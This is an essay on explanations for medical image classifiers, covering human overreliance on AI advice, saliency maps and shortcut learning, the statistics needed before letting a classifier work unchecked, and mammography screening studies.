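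Students who saw senseless highlights significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though anyone can see whether an animal is a cat and they could have judged the classifier by its record alone. They also expected it to fail more often on 50 new photographs. Students who saw sensible highlights gave no higher estimates than those who saw none.

People have some reason to trust a classifier less when it focuses on the grass, since it may be relying on a shortcut. But the students' reaction also means that a faithful map can reduce trust in a classifier if it highlights an odd region, while an unfaithful map that highlights the snout does not. People who can't check the answers themselves may have to judge the classifier only by whether its explanation looks sensible.

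Cost matters as well. Checking an answer takes effort, and a reviewer who has to get through many images will ask, consciously or not, whether it is worth it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the costs and benefits of thinking about a task against those of just accepting the AI's answer. In a simplified form, a check is worthwhile if

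$$q \, d \, v > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the classifier is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check reveals the error, $v$ is the value of catching it and $c$ is the cost of checking. The mole classifier was wrong on one photograph in six. If it were wrong on one in 20, the left side would be less than a third as large, so reviewers would have much less reason to check. A better classifier can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

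The formats differ in how much work they leave to the user. Similar images require a careful comparison, and a map requires the user to work out what the highlighted region means. A text supplies a finished argument, which makes the classifier's decision easier to agree with but no easier to check. Xu and colleagues suggest that lay people deferred to text most because it required less work.

The remaining cause is a lack of independent knowledge. A person who can't recognise the right answer has a $d$ close to zero in the formula, so checking isn't worthwhile however much effort she puts in. This fits the difference between everyday objects and dog breeds, and it probably explains part of the difference between lay people and physicians. Someone who already has a diagnosis in mind can use an explanation to test it, while someone without one will tend to form her opinion from the explanation.

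The experimenters made this worse by choosing similar images only from the predicted class, in both the mole and the dog studies. If the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the user saw three real melanomas and none of the harmless moles that might have looked even more like the photograph. Showing the closest matches from both classes would let an untrained user compare them, but neither study tested this.

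### Judging before seeing the answer

If people base their opinion on the explanation, an obvious remedy is to have them form an opinion before they see it. Xu and colleagues recommend this order for clinicians and call their results clear evidence for it. Columbia DBMI also reports that people who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more.

Final accuracy differed by only half a point among lay people and two points among physicians depending on whether the classifier's answer came first, and neither difference was significant. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average when the answer came first, but this wasn't significant either. The largest effect was among physicians with text, where the share rose by 19 points. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of roughly 19, so that increase amounts to about four people.

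The two orders also differed in whether people could see the classifier's advice when they gave their final answer. It was still on the screen for people who judged first, but had disappeared for people who saw the advice first. Hiding the advice might have made the second group more independent and cancelled out some of the harm from seeing it early.

If the main table's figures do come from people who judged first, the loss of 21.1 points occurred even though they had already committed to an answer, and many of them gave up a correct judgement after reading a few lines of text. In that case, judging first may reduce overreliance, but it doesn't prevent it.

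The clinic does get a useful record of when the classifier changed someone's mind, and Xu and colleagues propose asking a second person whenever this happens. For every 12 photographs, the group with text made a net 1.3 changes for the better (10 × 0.134) and 0.4 for the worse (2 × 0.211). If few people switched in the opposite direction, a second reader would check about two photographs in 12, which is far less work than reading everything twice, and roughly a quarter of those checked would contain a newly made error. But the second reader would never see the errors that the first person and the classifier both made, and the researchers haven't tested the idea.

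### Making people think, or making errors easy to see

Having people judge before they see the AI's answer is one of several "cognitive forcing" measures, which interrupt people before they can simply accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people who made decisions about food with an AI's help. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These measures reduced overreliance significantly compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation right away.

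People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a clinic that chose its software based on which version staff liked would probably pick the wrong one. On average, the designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, although the second group may need the help more. Staff who use the software every day might also learn to click through the interruptions, which a short experiment can't show.

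Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to make an AI's advice easier to check. In five experiments with a total of 731 people, participants looked for a maze's exit with advice from a simulated AI. Some explanations traced the proposed route, so people could see whether it ran into a wall. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money people could earn by being right. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made a difficult check easy.

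Most explanations of image classifiers don't let people verify the answer, as they can with a maze by following the proposed route to the exit. A map that marks part of a mole, for example, doesn't prove whether the mole is cancerous. The combination of text and map in the X-ray study is a little easier to check, because a reader can look at the marked place for the sign named in the text. This may be why adding maps reduced the overreliance that text had caused, though the experiment didn't test the reason.

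Xu and colleagues also suggest showing lay users how uncertain the classifier is in each case, and giving them similar images instead of text, because these encourage active comparison. Their results offer little support for using similar images. When the classifier was wrong, people shown similar images lost 17.0 points, more than people shown maps or no explanation, though the differences could be due to chance.

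Several of these remedies depend on knowledge that the nurse in the Thai clinic may not have. If she can't read a retina, she can only guess when asked to judge first, and making her wait won't help her see what is wrong. If a text and a map pointed to a dark spot below the centre of the retina, she could confirm that the spot is in the photograph, but she still wouldn't know whether it was a sign of disease. In the X-ray study, accurate descriptions of that kind led trained people to accept wrong diagnoses.

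## Can explanations reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong cue?

If the saliency map for a "refer" decision highlights the date stamp in the corner of the image instead of the eye, a nurse can suspect a problem even if she can't interpret a retinal photograph. Explanations may therefore help untrained people most with finding shortcuts like this, which ordinary accuracy tests are bad at detecting.

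### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually collect labelled images, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest, so any cue that predicts the label in the training images will also predict it in the test images. Suppose a collection shows snow behind 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies. A classifier that responds only to snow will get 95% of the test images right. On images where snow is equally common behind both animals, the same classifier will do no better than chance.

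Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write that networks tend to prefer simple features, such as watermarks and background textures, when several cues would work. They mention a network that predicted pneumonia from markers on the X-rays. The markers differed between hospitals, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Only images that break the usual pattern can expose such a shortcut in a test score. If a test set has 100 wolves and 100 huskies, and 95 of the wolves but only five of the huskies are pictured in snow, ten images break the pattern, too few to have much effect on the score.

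### Huskies in the snow

The best-known demonstration that explanations can expose a shortcut comes from the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It was a simple linear classifier trained on values from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

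The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but in the other two the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same images with LIME maps and answered again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

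| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers wanted participants who already knew that a classifier can pick up a cue that won't hold elsewhere, so they did not use lay people. The planted cue was large and easy to name, and 12 students named it before they saw a map, perhaps because both mistakes pointed to it. No control group looked at the images twice without maps, so a second look may account for some of the change. The experiment by Colin and colleagues, which did have a control group, suggests that lay people can also use maps to learn that a network relies on the background.

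The paper that introduced LIME reports testing people without machine-learning training, but only on text. Online workers looked at explanations of decisions by the classifier that sorted posts into Christianity and atheism, and crossed out words that shouldn't matter. Classifiers retrained without those words did better on web pages, and each round took a worker less than four minutes on average. But it is easier to judge whether a word such as "Posting" is relevant than to work out what a highlighted patch of an image means.

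### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a CNN and the other an older type that uses Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of an image's small patches. Both recognised horses well. The CNN's relevance-propagation maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

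The people looking at these maps were specialists in explanation methods, but no one had noticed the tag until the maps highlighted it. The specialists then edited photographs and confirmed their suspicion that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag weakened that classifier's "horse" decision and hardly affected the CNN's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

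The inventors of Grad-CAM used it to find a gender bias in a CNN that they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right in a further test. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. The researchers were already concerned about stereotypes in training data and had picked two professions with an obvious gender stereotype, so they probably had some idea of what to look for.

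The researchers then counted the people in the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained network classified 90% of images correctly. Counting the original network's errors separately for men and women could have raised the same suspicion without any maps.

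The third case concerns CNNs that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as the developers of several published classifiers. All the X-rays of infected patients came from a collection compiled from scientific papers and websites, and all the others came from a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore also predicted the disease. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, the researchers suspected from the start that the classifiers would rely on such differences.

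Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers looked for shortcuts only after performance fell on new datasets. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

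To test whether the networks relied on the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. The networks' outputs shifted towards the class in which that style of lettering was more common. The shift was significantly larger than with random patches of the same size, so altering the image did not by itself explain it.

In two of these three cases, poor results on new images first revealed the problem, and the maps then helped explain those results. But new images won't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from any hospital. If more men than women have the disease at both the training hospital and a new one, a network that relies partly on sex will pass a test at the new hospital too.

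### When the user doesn't suspect the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose a cue that the user has no reason to suspect. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In the training images for one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then measured how strongly each network relied on the cue:

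$$\text{score} = P\bigl(f(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the cue in training, $x$ is an image without the cue, and $x_{\text{cue}}$ is the same image with the cue added. The score is the share of images from other classes whose prediction changes to $j$ when the cue is added. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and those below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as clean.

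The saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the network relied on it. But they also highlighted it when the network did not rely on it. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity.

| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, clean | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, clean |
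|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on the tag. Some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps. Even so, a user who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude from the map alone that the network uses it.

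None of the saliency methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. TCAV, which tests only for concepts the user chooses, detected the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms, but it also failed to detect the blur.

A user who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. For such images, the bone-age maps of clean and tag-reliant networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. Similarity this low isn't enough to reveal the shortcut, because maps from two ordinary networks can differ even more. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained two networks of the same design on the same chest X-rays, and the two networks' SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of 0.18.

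*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But a clinic could use differences between clean and faulty networks only if it already had a network it knew to be clean.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

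| What people saw | Clean, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. The researchers conclude that the explanations were ineffective without a warning. That seems slightly too harsh, since people with SmoothGrad or TCAV recommended the faulty classifier less strongly than the clean one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. But an answer of 3, the middle of the scale, wouldn't stop a clinic from using the classifier.

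These results are compatible with the discovery of the horse tag. Nobody suspected that tag either, but it was visible, and the researchers looked at maps of "horse" decisions for photographs that contained it. Maps for horse photographs without the tag would not have revealed it, and if the cue had been a blur instead, a map could hardly have shown it.

### When the map highlights the right place

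A map that highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray is less reassuring than it seems, because an image that is the same for every patient can match the diseased area nearly as well. Arun and colleagues made one fixed mask by averaging the areas that experts had marked as diseased in other patients' X-rays. They compared this mask with maps from eight saliency methods, using a score that is highest when a map covers the diseased area and nothing else. For collapsed lungs, the fixed mask scored 0.142 and the saliency methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224. For pneumonia, the mask scored 0.465 and beat every method except XRAI, which scored 0.519. XRAI was also the best method for collapsed lungs, but its maps changed too little when the researchers scrambled the network's weights.

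The fixed mask contains no information about the network or the patient. A map can therefore match the usual location of a disease without being evidence that the network detected the disease there. For users who want the location, Arun and colleagues recommend networks trained to locate disease. Such networks scored 0.404 and 0.596, but their output wouldn't explain the original classifier's decision.

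*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists, who marked ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its brightest point fell inside the correct area 29.4% less often than the point radiologists picked. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

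The networks were very good at recognising support devices such as pacemakers, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Saporta and colleagues found that the brightest point on the Grad-CAM heat map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. When it missed, the network may have relied on something other than the device, or the map may have misrepresented what the network used.

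Developers still use maps as reassurance that a classifier relies on the right cues. For *PulmoX-Net*, a CNN that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed the Grad-CAM maps of 100 correctly classified images. In 93% of these, the map fell completely or partly on the lungs or chest. But in 9%, the reviewers also saw signs that the network was responding to irrelevant marks. If those nine maps are faithful, the network may rely on a shortcut that the other 91 don't reveal.

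### Sorting thousands of maps

Looking at maps one by one is slow, and the revealing images may be rare. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes a map for every image of a class and groups similar maps. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity of two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

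Identical maps get a similarity score of 1, very different maps get nearly 0, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls as maps differ more. SpRAy groups similar maps, so a person needs to look at only a few examples from each group. For the older horse classifier, it found four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

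SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the CNN, which had seemed sound by comparison. The software had added borders to make the photographs square. In aeroplane pictures these borders were mostly plain blue, and the CNN had learned to use them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed the shortcut by changing how the software filled the borders, which strongly affected the CNN's output.

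Grouping maps works less well for a cue that appears in different places in different images. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) studied a CNN that detects melanoma. Some of the photographs showed a ruler next to the lesion, and the researchers had added a black circle to others. Grouping ordinary maps revealed the circle, but the maps of images with rulers were scattered among the rest. When the researchers instead grouped relevance values from one of the network's inner layers, they found both the circle and the rulers.

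A very common cue can be hard to find because its maps don't stand out. Pahde and colleagues detected every shortcut they considered, but the best method varied from cue to cue, and they knew in advance which cues the images contained. An expert also had to decide whether each unusual group reflected a shortcut or a valid reason that the network rarely used. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy with little data and found that it struggled when features were complex and when very few images broke the link between cue and class.

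Recent concept methods can identify a cue that nobody specified in advance. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system, built on a vision-language model instead of a CNN, that analysed 29,967 skin images in which coloured calibration patches are associated with harmless lesions. The system produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being told about the patches. The researchers then removed the images with patches and retrained the final classifier, which reduced its reliance on the patches but did not eliminate it. Adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant lesion caused an error 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% of the time afterwards.

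*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search in a vision transformer by looking for features that influence a class but rarely accompany it in unbiased images, and reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. However, *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that in concept methods, a vector meant to represent a concept often relies on things that merely tend to appear with it. A "bleeding" vector might partly detect the kind of camera used for patients with bleeding. A search based on that vector could then miss a camera shortcut or report one that doesn't exist.

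### Is the evidence lopsided?

Explanations can arguably show that a classifier relies on the wrong cue, but they can't show that it never will. A single decision based on a hospital label refutes the claim that the classifier uses only signs of disease. A thousand maps that highlight signs of disease don't prove the claim, because the next image may contain a label that the classifier uses.

A map that highlights a label in the image doesn't establish that the classifier bases its decision on that label. Adebayo and colleagues got such maps even from clean networks, which hadn't learned the shortcut. Someone has to remove the label, or paste it onto other images, and see whether the output changes. A large change is strong evidence of a shortcut, and the user no longer has to rely on the map. If the change is tiny, the classifier may use the label a little but base its decisions mainly on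 the disease.

The second half is right about images without the cue, because their maps can look sensible whether or not the classifier has a shortcut. But it goes too far if it means that an unsuccessful search is never evidence. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the classifier has a shortcut, and $d$ the probability that the search would find it. If we ignore false alarms, the probability of a shortcut after finding nothing is

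$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 30% and the search would find nine shortcuts in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 4%. If it would find only two in ten, the probability is still about 26%. What counts is how good the search is, and the number of maps is only part of that. Suppose a share $r$ of the images contains the cue, and the map reveals it in a share $m$ of those. The probability that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen maps reveals the cue is

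$$d = 1 - (1 - r\,m)^n$$

If a tag appears in one image out of five and always shows up on the map, ten maps have an 89% chance of revealing it. For a tag in one image out of 100, that chance falls to about 10%, and it takes 230 maps to reach 90%. Joseph Janizek, who worked on the COVID-19 study, similarly told the Allen School that a system may seem fine on a handful of X-rays. If maps can't show the cue at all, as with a blurred background, $m$ is zero and more maps of the same kind don't help. The formula also leaves out the chance that the person viewing the maps misses the cue or doesn't recognise it as irrelevant.

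We can estimate $d$ by testing the search on shortcuts that we know exist. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does something similar for collections of COVID-19 X-rays. The researchers first checked that their detectors could find particular kinds of shortcut, then used them on real collections. In one public collection, they found differences in sharpness and contrast between the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. They found no such shortcuts in three others. Because of the earlier check, these negative results are evidence that the three collections lack the kinds of shortcut the detectors can find, but they don't rule out other kinds.

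A clinic could test its own search for wrong cues in the same way. The developer would train a copy of the retina classifier on photographs in which diseased eyes have a small mark in the corner, and the clinic would check whether its nurses find the mark from the maps without a hint. If most do, and they find nothing similar in the real classifier, the real classifier is less likely to rely on that kind of shortcut. Finding a corner mark would be little evidence that the nurses could find a shortcut based on blur or lighting.

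## What justifies letting a classifier work without a person checking each image?

Before the nurse's clinic stops sending every photograph to a specialist, it needs to know how often the classifier is wrong, including for reasons that no map can show. The clinic can measure this directly by picking images at random, establishing the right answer for each one, and counting the classifier's errors.

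### What a clean run proves

Suppose a developer shows the nurse 12 randomly chosen outputs with saliency maps. Every output is correct, and every map highlights a plausible part of the retina. If the classifier's true error rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate still possible is the one that would produce a clean run 5% of the time:

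$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 12 images the limit is about 22%, so a classifier that is wrong on one image in five could plausibly pass this demonstration. The approximation $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three, is rough for 12 images but close for larger numbers. To get the limit below 1 in 1,000, the clinic needs about 3,000 images with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error.

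The maps don't lower the 22%, because 12 sensible maps can't rule out a shortcut. If the developer picked the examples instead of drawing them at random, the calculation doesn't apply.

A single error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. In German breast cancer screening, radiologists find cancer in about six women per 1,000, so software that called every mammogram normal would disagree with them only 0.6% of the time. The clinic has to count missed cancers separately. By the rule of three, a system has to detect 60 cancers without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 5% of them. At that rate of cancer, the clinic would need to test about 10,000 women.

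The nurse can't read a retina, so she also needs specialists or later medical records to find out which outputs were wrong. The specialist checks that the clinic would like to drop therefore provide some of the evidence for dropping them. But the Thai specialists missed more disease than the system did, so the clinic would need a stricter standard than their readings, such as the separate expert panel in that study.

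The clinic should then compare the result with the result when people check the images, because reviewers make mistakes too. In the mole experiment, the lay reviewers were less accurate than the classifier they were reviewing.

All these calculations assume that future images will resemble the tested ones. Three thousand results without an error from one camera and one group of patients don't put any limit on the error rate with a different camera. The images must also be independent, so 3,000 photographs of 300 patients are weaker evidence than 3,000 photographs of different people. If the developer replaces the network, the count strictly has to start again.

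### Letting the classifier pass on uncertain images

A classifier can handle some images alone even if it isn't reliable on all of them, as long as an abstention rule passes the uncertain ones to a person. Such a rule needs a confidence score, a threshold and a set of labelled images not used in training.

The score is often the softmax probability. It is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for other scores. Developers check this by grouping held-out images by score and counting the correct answers in each group. If the network is overconfident, they often divide all class scores by the same number before applying softmax. The class scores of 4, 2 and 1 used earlier gave probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Dividing them by 2 first gives 63%, 23% and 14%, which lowers the top probability but keeps the classes in the same order.

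Calibration helps people interpret the number, but a threshold can work without it. The threshold only requires that risky images tend to score differently from safe ones. The developer tries several thresholds on the held-out images and counts the errors among the images that the classifier would have handled alone. For an imaginary retina classifier that scores disease from 0 to 1, the results on 10,000 photographs might look like this:

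| Clear the eye if the score is below | Cleared without a person | Diseased eyes among them | Error rate found | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,000 | 2 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 0.05 | 6,000 | 9 | 0.15% | 0.26% |
| 0.10 | 8,000 | 40 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

Moving the threshold from 0.02 to 0.10 reduces the number of photographs specialists must read from 6,000 to 2,000, but the classifier then clears 40 diseased eyes instead of two. The clinic can't decide from statistics alone whether that is acceptable. Once it has chosen a threshold, the clinic should test that threshold on new images, because the good results that led to the choice were probably due partly to luck.

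*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes the same trade-off in a Norwegian study of 30,724 screening examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI classified as high-risk, they would have had about 70% less to read but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The study was retrospective, so the software did not affect what happened to the women.

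Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. It gives a set of classes, rather than a single class, and the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The developer takes 999 held-out images and computes, for each, 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The 950th smallest result becomes the cut-off. If it is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. An eye with 0.9 for "healthy" gets a set with one class, and the classifier can act alone. An eye with 0.55 for "healthy" and 0.45 for "refer" gets both, and goes to a person. The guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated, but it requires new images to come from the same source as the held-out ones. It is also an average over all images. If 5% of patients have the disease, sets that are wrong for every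 one of them and right for everyone else still meet the 95% target. Developers can avoid this by computing a separate cut-off for each class.

### Why a fixed threshold stops working

Suppose the clinic clears every eye that scores below 0.05, then buys a camera whose images raise every score by 0.03. A healthy eye that used to score 0.04 now scores 0.07 and goes to a specialist, who soon notices the extra work. If the camera lowers every score by 0.03 instead, a diseased eye that used to score 0.07 now scores 0.04, and the classifier clears it. In both cases, the network ranks the eyes as well as before, but the threshold is in the wrong place.

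Something like the first case happened to Google's mammography system in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 12 screening sites, where the system scored 9,266 women's mammograms without influencing their care. The researchers had set its thresholds using images from around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. At one screening service, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

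After about two weeks the researchers moved the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. They met this target at one service, where the system recalled 6.7% and the first reader 4.7%, but at the other the system still recalled 10%. The network ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as it had before, scoring 0.98 both in London and in the older data on the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

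Equipment may have been part of the cause. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's older model. The human readers had also become more cautious over the years about recalling women, and the mix of patients had changed.

Monitoring can detect changes like these quickly if they affect something the clinic can count straight away, such as the share of images the classifier clears, the distribution of its scores or the type of camera. Missed disease takes much longer to show up. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as a substitute because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. But the recall rate also varied a good deal from week to week, so a small shift is hard to tell from chance.

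A shift can also go unnoticed if the totals stay the same. If a new camera makes the classifier clear a few more diseased eyes and refer a few more healthy ones, the overall referral rate may not change. Problems that affect one group of patients are even harder to detect. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the system with human readers requires 150 to 200 cancers in each group, but there were only 73 altogether at two services over two months.

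### A certificate to report mammograms unread

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that it had received a CE mark for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Medical devices need a CE mark for sale in the European Union, and Vara describes this one as the first of its kind for breast imaging. It covers only organised screening programmes, not women who come to a doctor with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

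The software reports only the examinations it classifies as clearly normal and abstains on the rest, which at least one radiologist reads, so it never diagnoses cancer by itself. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and according to Vara about 97% of those mammograms are normal, so even a cautious rule can save a lot of reading.

Vara gives most of the credit to a monitoring system called ATMON rather than to the networks. The company says ATMON checks each site's threshold, tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, and monitors how many women the site recalls and how many cancers it finds. If any of these goes outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything, which the company compares to an autopilot returning control to the pilots.

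This is a sensible response to the kind of shift Kelly and colleagues observed. But Vara's two statements don't include the limits or how often a site has crossed them, so outsiders can't judge from them how quickly ATMON would detect a problem or how large the problem would have to be.

Neither statement uses saliency maps or any other explanation as a justification. Nobody looks at an examination that the software reports alone, so nobody would read an explanation of the result at the time. It could still help someone who later investigates a missed cancer.

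The company doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately, because national guidelines would have to allow it first. Constantin also points out that Vara's best-known study tested a different way of using the software.

### What PRAIM tested

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report that study, PRAIM, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Bunk co-founded Vara. The study covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either radiologist found something suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman.

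Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. It gave every examination a score between 0 and 1 and used two thresholds, which the developers had set on separate German data. It tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal and provided a "safety net" for very suspicious ones. If the radiologist found nothing when she first read the images without help, the software showed a warning, marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. The 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software formed the AI group, and the other 201,079 the control group.

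| Per 1,000 women, after statistical adjustment | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Radiologists detected 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no significant change in recalls. In 204 women, they found a cancer after accepting a safety-net warning. The marked region is the closest this system comes to an explanation, and it may have helped radiologists see what they had missed. The study can't separate the effect of the marked region from the effect of the warning.

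More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so finding them isn't always a benefit.

The women weren't randomly assigned to the groups. Some radiologists preferred to read normal-tagged examinations with Vara's software and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so the correction accounts for much of the advantage. It seems reasonable, and the result held up in several checks, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it.

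The examinations that the classifier tagged as normal matter most in deciding whether mammograms can go unread. Radiologists found 45 cancers among these 262,055 examinations, which made up 56.7% of the total. That is 1.7 cancers per 10,000 examinations, and 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be roughly 1.3 to 2.3 per 10,000. A collection of explained examples could not give nearly so precise an estimate.

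Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The 45 cancers would have gone undetected at that visit, but the detection rate in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. This is good evidence that leaving these examinations unread could work in German screening, but it is a calculation, since radiologists remained responsible for every examination in the study.

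Radiologists might read differently if they saw only the harder cases. After the examinations tagged as normal were removed, about 14 per 1,000 of the remaining women had a detected cancer, instead of six. Radiologists might become more alert, or they might call back more healthy women for further tests.

The count of 45 also includes only cancers that radiologists found. If the "normal" tag made them less careful, they would have overlooked some of the software's mistakes. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. These groups aren't directly comparable, because radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, but overreliance would produce a difference in this direction.

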